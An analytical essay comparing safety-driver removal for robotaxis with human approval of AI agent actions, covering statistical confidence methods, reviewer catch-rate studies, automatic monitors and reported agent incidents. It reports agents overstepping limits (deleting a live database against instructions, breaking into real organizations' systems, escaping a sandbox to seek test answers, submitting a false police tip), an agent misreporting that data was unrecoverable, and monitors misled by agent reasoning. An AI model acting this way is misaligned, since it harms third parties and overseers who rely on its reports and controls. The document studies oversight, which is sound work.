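Zhao and colleagues extend their method to cars that move to a new city or receive new software. The assessor also states how confident they are, φ, that the failure rate will be no higher after the change than before. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the prior confidence was 90 percent. If φ is 100 percent, the cars need no further driving after the change. At 99 percent they need about 19 million more miles, and at 80 percent about 170 million.

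The researchers do not apply this to removing a safety driver, but doing so also changes the conditions. φ is then the confidence that the car will crash no more often alone than it did with a driver. That is true only if the driver caused at least as many crashes as they prevented, and few developers could claim much confidence in that.

If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, the method gives no confidence in the new conditions, however many clean miles the cars have driven. With θ at 90 percent, this cut-off is 10 percent. A developer who thinks safety drivers are almost certainly preventing crashes would have a φ below the cut-off, and would have to build the case from evidence about the system alone.

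The company could more easily defend a weaker claim, that without drivers its cars would crash at no more than some multiple of the supervised rate. If it has good evidence that drivers catch no more than 80 percent of potential crashes, and that b and n are negligible, the multiple is five. To show that the cars alone would have less than one serious crash per million miles, it would then need 15 million supervised miles without a serious crash, compared with 3 million driverless miles.

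All these calculations treat the failure rate as a single number. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, objects that risk varies with traffic, weather and type of road, so a claim that holds for one mix of driving can fail for another. Popov proposes estimating the risk in each set of conditions separately, along with how often each occurs. A company that did this could remove drivers first where its evidence is strongest, though it would have fewer miles of data for each set of conditions.

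### Extending trust a little at a time

Bishop and colleagues ask how likely the system is to get through its next period of operation without a mishap. Answering this requires less than proving that its failure rate is low. In a process they call bootstrapping, a company can then start with a small fleet and use each safe period to justify a somewhat larger one.

Their calculation starts with the assessor's confidence that the system has no fault capable of causing the mishap, or that the risk is too small to matter over the period in question. It then assumes the worst case for the remaining probability, which is a fault that causes mishaps rarely enough to have caused none so far but often enough to cause one soon. The result depends on how long the next period is compared with the mishap-free record so far.

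| Next period, compared with past mishap-free operation | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 50% |
| Half as long | 72% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 3 times as long | 90% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

To end up 95 percent confident, the company needs much less prior confidence for a short step, but nearly 95 percent for a very long one, because the past record is then too small to add much.

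In one example, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 percent confidence that the next period will pass without one. The next period can then be up to three times as long as the record so far. The company runs one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine, with each car driving 10,000 kilometres a month. After these 13 car-months of safe operation, it can run another 39, which takes nine cars a little over four months. This threefold limit is an approximation that holds only for about the first 100 car-months.

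A record of safe operation justifies a shorter future period when the fleet is growing, because more cars accumulate driving faster. If the required confidence is 95 percent and the prior is 92 percent, a year of safe operation by a fleet of constant size justifies five more years. If the company has been adding cars at a steady rate and continues to do so, the year justifies only about 17 more months. In another example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then starts adding ten a month. The period it can be confident about immediately drops to 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year would keep that period above 15 months.

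The calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, so a driverless car's clean record has to start when the safety driver leaves. Earlier miles can still support the prior. This version of the method also provides no confidence after a single mishap. A robotaxi company would therefore have to apply it to serious crashes, since any large fleet will have minor ones, if only because other drivers run into its cars.

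### A plan for removing the driver

These methods all work better if a company plans the removal as an experiment. The first step is to freeze the software, so that the results describe the version that will drive alone. This delays improvements, and it would be wrong to withhold a fix for a known danger just to keep the data consistent. A reasonable compromise is to allow urgent fixes but treat each as a new version, with its own argument that it is no worse than the last. Waymo's school bus fault came from a routine release after 100 million miles, so even an apparently minor update can affect safety. California's draft rules require companies to report which software version each test vehicle runs, but the minimum mileage counts all miles driven under the permit, not just those driven by one version.

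The company should then change one condition at a time. When it removes the safety driver, it should keep the streets, hours and weather limits the same for a while, so that a change in the crash rate is easier to interpret. California's rules encourage this, because a company must test new conditions with a safety driver before its driverless cars operate in them. This approach slows expansion, and the company pays safety drivers for longer. It may also be unfair to people in the first neighbourhood, who bear the early risk and did not agree to it.

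Before removing the safety driver, the company needs to estimate the catch rate. It could stage mistakes on a closed track, without telling drivers which runs contain one, and count how many they correct in time. If they correct 45 out of 50, the estimate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 78 to 97 percent. If b and n are negligible, the driverless crash rate could then be anywhere from about 5 to 30 times the supervised one. Narrowing that range would take hundreds of staged mistakes, and they would have to resemble the ones the software really makes. Drivers on a track may also be more alert than drivers on a long shift. Staging mistakes in traffic would be more realistic, but it would endanger people who had not agreed to take part.

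The crash, braking and system failure reports that California requires do not include a catch rate. Waymo's counterfactual simulations are a partial substitute, and implied a catch rate of about 59 percent for contacts of any severity.

A safety driver can safely leave some mistakes uncorrected for a while. If a car stops behind a parked delivery van on a quiet street, the driver could wait two minutes before steering around it. The company would learn whether the software can get past the van without the driver's help, how quickly remote staff respond and whether their advice is right. This is one of the few ways to learn about n while someone is still on board. The drawbacks are that other people lose time and the driver may misjudge which mistakes are harmless. A blocked lane could delay an ambulance, so the driver must be free to end the test at any moment. Mistakes that could injure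 someone should be tested on a track or in simulation.

When the driver leaves, exposure should start small. Tesla began with "a few" cars, and only 5 to 10 percent of Waymo's rides were driverless in early 2020. Neither company appears to have published a calculation linking the size of each step to the safety record supporting it, as bootstrapping would require. The California DMV can now limit a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather it drives in, when public safety requires it. A small fleet limits the harm from a hidden fault, but it cannot reveal problems that come with scale, such as the surge of help requests that stranded Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. A company would have to simulate those problems and check for them again each time the fleet grows.

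The main ethical argument against going slowly is that people die while a safer technology is delayed. Strigini mentions another RAND report that favoured rapid adoption, despite the difficulty of proving safety, to make the roads much safer sooner. He notes that this raises the question of whether it is right to transfer risk between future and current road users. The argument is strongest when there is already good evidence that the system is safer than people, and much weaker when the system's only record comes from supervised driving, because nobody yet knows whether waiting causes deaths or prevents them.

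Finally, the company should decide before removing the driver what would make it bring the driver back. Suppose it expects one serious crash per million miles, but the true rate is five. Over the first 500,000 driverless miles, a rule to restore drivers after two serious crashes would detect the problem 71 percent of the time, while a three-crash rule would detect it 46 percent of the time. If the company's estimate was right, the two-crash rule would still bring drivers back needlessly 9 percent of the time, and the three-crash rule would do so 1 percent of the time.

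Under both rules, no one acts until people are hurt or nearly hurt. A better plan would also count warning signs that occur more often, such as near-collisions, traffic violations and cars stuck in live lanes. The California DMV can order a company to restore its drivers, but its power does not depend on a published threshold, so the decision may come after an argument about whether the latest crash was bad luck. A threshold agreed in advance would leave less to argue about. The company would also have to keep enough trained drivers available, because otherwise its only quick response would be to suspend the service.

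## What does a record of human approvals show about an AI agent?

An AI agent's log of approvals and refusals has the same weakness as a supervised driving record. If a person approved nearly everything the agent proposed, the agent may have proposed very few harmful actions, or the person may have stopped reading the requests. Finding out which is true is easier for an agent than for a robotaxi, because the log can include each refused action in full, and testers can insert fake dangerous requests to see whether the person catches them without putting anyone at risk.

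### From proposed command to consent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, is an example of step-by-step approval. A user describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent can read and search files without asking, but before it changes a file or runs a command, it pauses and shows the user the proposed action. If the user approves, the agent takes the action and continues from the result; if not, it can propose another way to do the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this a safe default, but noted that users can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent keeps asking for approval.

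Users can avoid approval requests by clicking "don't ask again" for a type of command, writing a rule that always allows it, or starting the agent in a mode that skips approval. Some rules cover more than they seem to. For example, a rule that allows anything run through the programming language Python covers almost any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet.

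Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands, and 62 percent had either skipped approval entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions that month began with approval switched off.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for individual and team subscribers. A separate AI model now checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so most actions run without a person seeing them first. The program goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The automatic check stays on when the user leaves, so its successes and failures are part of the system's own record.

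A user's permission settings determine what an approval log contains. If the user has allowed all Python commands in advance, the log has no decisions about them, so a record of 500 approvals in a row may leave out the riskiest things the agent did.

### Two agents with the same approval record

Suppose Agent A proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1 percent would be harmful. Its reviewers refuse 60 percent of the harmful actions and 3 percent of the harmless ones. Agent B proposes half as many harmful actions, but its reviewers refuse only 20 percent of them, along with 3.5 percent of the harmless ones.

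| Per 10,000 proposed actions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions proposed | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful actions refused | 60 | 10 |
| Harmless actions refused | 297 | 348 |
| Approval rate | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Harmful actions that run | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful actions that would run unreviewed | 100 | 50 |

Agent A would do twice as much harm without its reviewers, but approval rates and incident counts are the same. The approval rate is less informative than the incident count because it depends mostly on harmless actions. If Agent A had proposed no harmful actions, its approval rate would have been 97 percent instead of 96.4.

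Real approval rates are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reported that users approved 93 percent of requests. By August, they approved 97 percent. The agent may have improved, users may have become less careful, or the mix of requests may have changed.

A refusal also doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. They probably read plans more closely, but they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

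The company could use the full log to estimate how many harmful actions each agent proposed. An expert would first count the refused actions that would have been harmful, 60 for Agent A and 10 for Agent B. The company would then measure the catch rate by occasionally showing reviewers a fake dangerous command. If Agent A's reviewers catch 60 percent of the fakes and Agent B's catch 20 percent, dividing 60 by 0.6 and 10 by 0.2 gives the correct totals, 100 and 50. The method works only if the fakes are as hard to spot as the agent's real mistakes. If the fakes are easier to spot and Agent A's reviewers catch 80 percent of them, the estimate for Agent A falls to 75.

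The expert could also audit a random sample of approved actions. About one in 240 of Agent A's approved actions is harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about four.

### How often do people catch an agent's mistakes?

Anthropic ran a fake-command test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

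The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that it was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11 percent. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases of Claude Code overstepping its instructions, the check missed 17 percent. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out any overstepping that nobody noticed.

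The testers had no project of their own to protect, so people may do better in real work. Anthropic was also using the result to promote automatic review. On the other hand, the planted command was meant to be obvious, and many real mistakes are subtler.

If Agent A's reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of its 100 harmful actions, about 86 would run, and removing the reviewers would add only about 14 more. Inattentive reviewers therefore make the incident count a better guide to how the agent would perform alone, but they also let more harm through.

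People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones, close to how Agent A's reviewers performed.

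But more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, which often reminded participants to be careful. They approved about 73 percent of all actions. If only 1 percent had been out of bounds, participants who were just as careful would have approved about 94 percent.

Yan's participants also disagreed about what was acceptable. When they had to approve every action, 79 percent refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12 percent refused a call to the airport that nobody had requested. Some may have welcomed the call. A reviewer's refusals therefore partly reflect personal preference, even when the researcher has defined in advance which actions are unacceptable.

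The design of the approval system may matter too. Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules. They then approved 67 percent of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan recruited some of this group separately. Still, a company could change its agent's record by redesigning the approval system, even if the agent stayed the same.

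People also miss mistakes when they review finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had warned participants that these covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, and from 17 percent for beginners to 57 percent for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

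Self-reported confidence would not have identified these reviewers' bad approvals. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their certainty that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better sign, with reviewers averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that difference may be the time it took to fix the code.

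Results are similar for research and writing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged answers from a web-browsing agent. They recognized 39 to 65 percent of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen summarized the agent's work, although the questions differed too. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. A redesigned screen helped another group of 12 find errors faster, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy and made them more confident when they missed an error. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, people generally judged drafts less accurately when the drafts contained planted errors.

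Many professionals admit they don't read every request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. About 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If they do, they should catch a larger share of the actions that look risky, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

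### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent among people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

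Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes they catch, because people interrupt for many reasons, as with disengagements. In about 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. If experienced users' turns also contain more actions, interruptions per action may not have risen.

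Interruption is also a weaker backup than approval. An agent that needs approval waits for it, but one that runs freely may delete a folder before the user reads the command. To interrupt in time, the user has to be watching, like a safety driver, but some users switch off approval so that they can do something else.

A fall in interventions is more convincing evidence that an agent has improved when someone also measures the results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the employees had merely become careless, the success rate would probably not have risen so much. But an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded, and both figures still measure the agent and the person together.

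Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and automatic review, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. This doesn't show that agents are safer without a human backup, because the automatic check was blocking some actions and users could choose the mode for each task. Anthropic didn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the overall rates of harm are unknown.

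### Where the comparison with driving holds

In both cases, an early correction hides the mistakes that might have followed. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the user's files for other credentials. If the user refuses the first search, the log doesn't show whether the agent would have used a password it found. The figure of 100 harmful actions for an unreviewed Agent A assumes that refusals don't affect what the agent does next. If each harmful action that runs tends to lead to another, the true total is higher. It could also be lower, because an agent may respond to a refusal by proposing the same harmful action in a different form, and each proposal is counted.

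Some failures appear only when nobody is there to answer an agent's questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often during its most complex tasks as during its simplest. It most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches. Without a user, the agent has to guess or give up, and a record made while users were answering its questions doesn't show how well it guesses.

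Attention fades in both settings, as decades of vigilance research would suggest. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is one sign. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly since the failure. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as it improves, as can happen with safety drivers.

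### Where it breaks down

**Many of an agent's actions can be undone.** Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. A programmer can often restore the previous version of a file, so a review after the work is finished can still prevent harm if someone notices the mistake before anyone relies on the work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74 percent of practitioners said they review an agent's changes by hand.

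Being able to undo actions also makes better tests possible. A company can give the agent a disposable copy of a project, let it work without approval and then examine what it did. This shows what happens after the agent's first mistake, whereas a safety driver on a public road can't let the car continue after a dangerous one. The copy has to resemble the real project, including its connections to other systems, or the test will miss the mistakes that matter most. A model may also behave differently when it infers that someone is watching or testing it.

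**Models change within months.** Anthropic's account of how it built automatic review refers to Claude Opus 4.6, and its August announcement refers to Claude Opus 5. Car software changes often too, but a company can test each release on the same streets before it removes the drivers. A business that uses someone else's AI model may have no say in when the developer replaces it, so a year of approvals could mostly concern models it no longer uses.

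**Tasks vary more than roads do.** An action can range from correcting a spelling mistake to changing a company's customer database, so an error rate per action averages very different risks. Thousands of harmless text edits are weak evidence that an agent can safely change the database. The approved actions may also come disproportionately from easy work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

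**People give an agent different work when they no longer have to approve its actions.** They can, for example, assign it a job that takes all night. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, already runs research agents overnight with automatic review, according to Anthropic. Robotaxi companies also move to harder streets over time, but in California they need permission and must test the new conditions first. A user can give an agent harder work just by typing a more ambitious request.

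A shift toward longer tasks can make even an accurate estimate of an agent's harmful actions misleading. Suppose 0.5 percent of an agent's actions are harmful on short tasks and 2 percent on long ones. While users approve each step, 90 percent of its actions come from short tasks, so 0.65 percent of all the actions it proposes are harmful. After they switch approval off, half of its actions come from long tasks, and the share that are harmful rises to 1.25 percent. A company that knew exactly how many harmful actions its reviewers had stopped would still expect only about half the harm that follows. To avoid this error, it would have to estimate the rates for short and long tasks separately and predict how users will divide their work between them.

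## What happened when AI agents acted without step-by-step approval?

AI agents working without step-by-step approval have deleted a customer's database, broken into real organizations' computer systems and sent police a false tip about a killing. In most of the cases that developers have disclosed, nobody was watching the agent at the time, and the people affected learned what had happened weeks or months later. Reported harm is rare compared with the amount of work agents do alone, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how rare it is.

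### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data.

Lemkin was the only person who could have intervened, and he discovered the loss himself while still working on the project. No software enforced his instruction, so the agent could fail to follow it. If the agent had needed his consent to run each command, he could have refused, provided the request made clear that the command would erase live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones. That separation protects users even if they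 have stopped reading approval requests.

### Tests that reached real systems

The most serious cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests.

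In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the library's own security removed it. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

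A safety driver may have two seconds to prevent a crash, but these runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so staff at Anthropic or its partner could have stopped any of them if someone had been watching. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search its records. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light in August. Anthropic reported it in September.

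Step-by-step approval would probably have stopped Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model's written reasoning included a statement that publishing the code on the real internet would be wrong. Anthropic thinks the lengths the model went to would have alerted a human participant. Approval might not have prevented the attack on the company with the matching name, because a reviewer would have shared the testers' mistaken belief that the environment was sealed, and the exercise called for attacking a target with that name.

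Step-by-step approval would also have taken a lot of reviewers' time. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs. If each run had included only 100 actions and a reviewer had spent ten seconds on each, approving them all would have taken about 39,000 hours, or nearly 20 years of full-time work.

OpenAI's own case was different because its models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over five days an agent broke into several outside computers to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's staff had five days to stop it. A person asked to approve the first outside connection could easily have refused, since there should not have been any. But approval works only if the agent can't get around the software that requests it, which is hard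 to guarantee with a model that can find unknown flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. AISI's staff were able to intervene. Step-by-step approval had a better chance of working here than in Anthropic's tests because a reviewer would have known that the connection was live. AISI published its report on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

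### Why earlier testing gave no warning

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded instead that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and were reckless in pursuing the task.

Researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and changed what it could see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, and went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

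Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. A robotaxi company has the same problem when a hazard never comes up on its test routes, but an AI developer can build the missing test afterwards. In Anthropic's simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show how they would behave in a real one.

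### Forms, files and a false police tip

Agents have also overstepped in tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a token, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents.

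In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and filled in the tip form. The message, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". No one was approving the agent's actions. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

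Human approval would very likely have prevented the false tip, because anyone who read the message would have known that an AI model had not seen a suspect. The test relied instead on rules that prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. A human reviewer can refuse an action that whoever wrote the rules never thought of. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

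It is less clear that approval would have helped in Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into the government's Medicare Statistics Portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Looking up files on a public statistics site is routine research, so a reviewer would have had to notice when the agent moved from published files to restricted ones. Some approval systems also let agents read files without approval.

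OpenAI or the portal's operators could have stopped the Medicare agent if either had been monitoring it closely. OpenAI then took months to disclose the breach, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the government was slow too. The breach became public in September, the same month OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

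### How often do agents cause harm?

Most published incidents come without a count of all the actions agents took, so they don't give a rate. The three searches and tests that do have a total give wildly different answers:

| What the total covers | Total | Runs with unauthorized access or actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 with internet access | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| Anthropic's first search, of cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
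| Anthropic's wider search, including training and other tests | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The highest share is about 14 million times the lowest, mainly because the totals count different things. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from settings in which the agent had no internet access and could not have harmed an outsider. Including them lowers the share, just as dividing a robotaxi's school-bus violations by all the miles it drove would understate how often it breaks the rules around school buses. AISI's figure is closer to the risk when an agent has both the opportunity and a strong push to overstep, but it comes from one model, one kind of task and only 43 runs. With so few runs, the true share in that setting could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 percent.

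The published cases look worse than ordinary use partly because models in the cybersecurity tests were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack. That seems reasonable for the break-ins, but the Replit deletion happened to a paying customer doing ordinary work.

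The total can also understate the number of incidents, because developers decide what to search and what to publish. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Its first search missed an incident, and the victims Anthropic contacted had not detected the intrusions. A developer that has reported no incidents may have safer agents, or it may not have searched for incidents.

Supporters of unsupervised agents can fairly reply that nearly all of the agents' work causes no reported harm. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes Anthropic's safety findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that, in the company's monitoring, the model worked around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses and transferred data without authorization in fewer than 1 in 500,000.

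These rates are low per response, but a long task can involve many responses. If a task takes 1,000 responses and the true rate of working around restrictions is at the 1 in 10,000 limit, about one task in ten would include at least one case. The real share of tasks could be far lower, because the limit is only an upper bound and cases may cluster in a few tasks, or higher if the monitoring misses some cases.

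### How much can agents finish without help?

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results, grouped by how long each task would take a person:

| Length of task for a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
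|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress, but the averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded unaided in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A manager who applied the 46 percent figure to the second kind of work would expect nearly twice as many successes as the agents achieved.

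An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), comes closest to comparing agents with and without human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Anyone who counted all the successes would therefore credit the agents with more than twice as many as they achieved unaided.

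The agents might have completed some of the tasks in which someone stepped in without help, since some interventions are unnecessary, as with safety drivers. Suppose 55 of 100 successful tasks involved an intervention, and the agent would have completed 20 of those 55 anyway. It would then have succeeded in 65 of the 100 by itself, not just the 45 completed without intervention. OpenAI also used an AI model to classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones, and its researchers chose which tasks to give the agents.

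A fairer comparison would be much easier to run with agents than on the road. A company could randomly allow human help on half of a set of tasks and start every agent from the same kind of disposable copy of the project. If agents succeeded 46 percent of the time alone and 60 percent of the time with help, about 200 tasks in each half would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

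Task success is also a poor measure of safety. An agent that gives up on a task has usually done no harm, but the agents in the cybersecurity incidents caused harm because they kept trying. A grader that checks only the final answer could even count an agent as successful when it stole the answer from another company's computers.

### Automatic checks in place of approval

People can't watch all this work as it happens. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher watching full-time would see less than a third of it. Developers have therefore begun to replace some human approval with automatic checks.

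Until this summer, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the tests finished. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new real-time check. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because an agent that is only blocked may look for a way around the restriction.

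The best published error rates are still those for Claude Code's automatic review, which missed 11 and 17 percent of harmful actions in Anthropic's two tests. Anthropic also tried its checks on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Claude Code's automatic review would have blocked two, and the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. These results don't establish a catch rate, because Anthropic already knew what it was looking for and three cases are too few. A check that stops only half of such incidents would have a one in eight chance of stopping all three.

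A separate set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. A monitor given only the agent's actions would not have had this misleading explanation, but it would also have lacked evidence that can reveal a bad plan.

Automatic checks also depend on how people respond to the warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers in its training programme had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer.

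An automatic check that stops a larger share of harmful actions than a person would can still allow more harm in total, because it lets the agent do more. Suppose 1 percent of the actions an agent attempts are harmful. With step-by-step approval, it attempts 1,000 actions a day, and its user stops 6 of the 10 harmful ones, so 4 go ahead. With an automatic check that stops 89 percent of harmful actions, the agent doesn't have to wait for approval and attempts 10,000 actions a day. The check stops 89 of the 100 harmful ones, so 11 go ahead. Daily harm nearly triples even though the harm per action falls by almost three-quarters.
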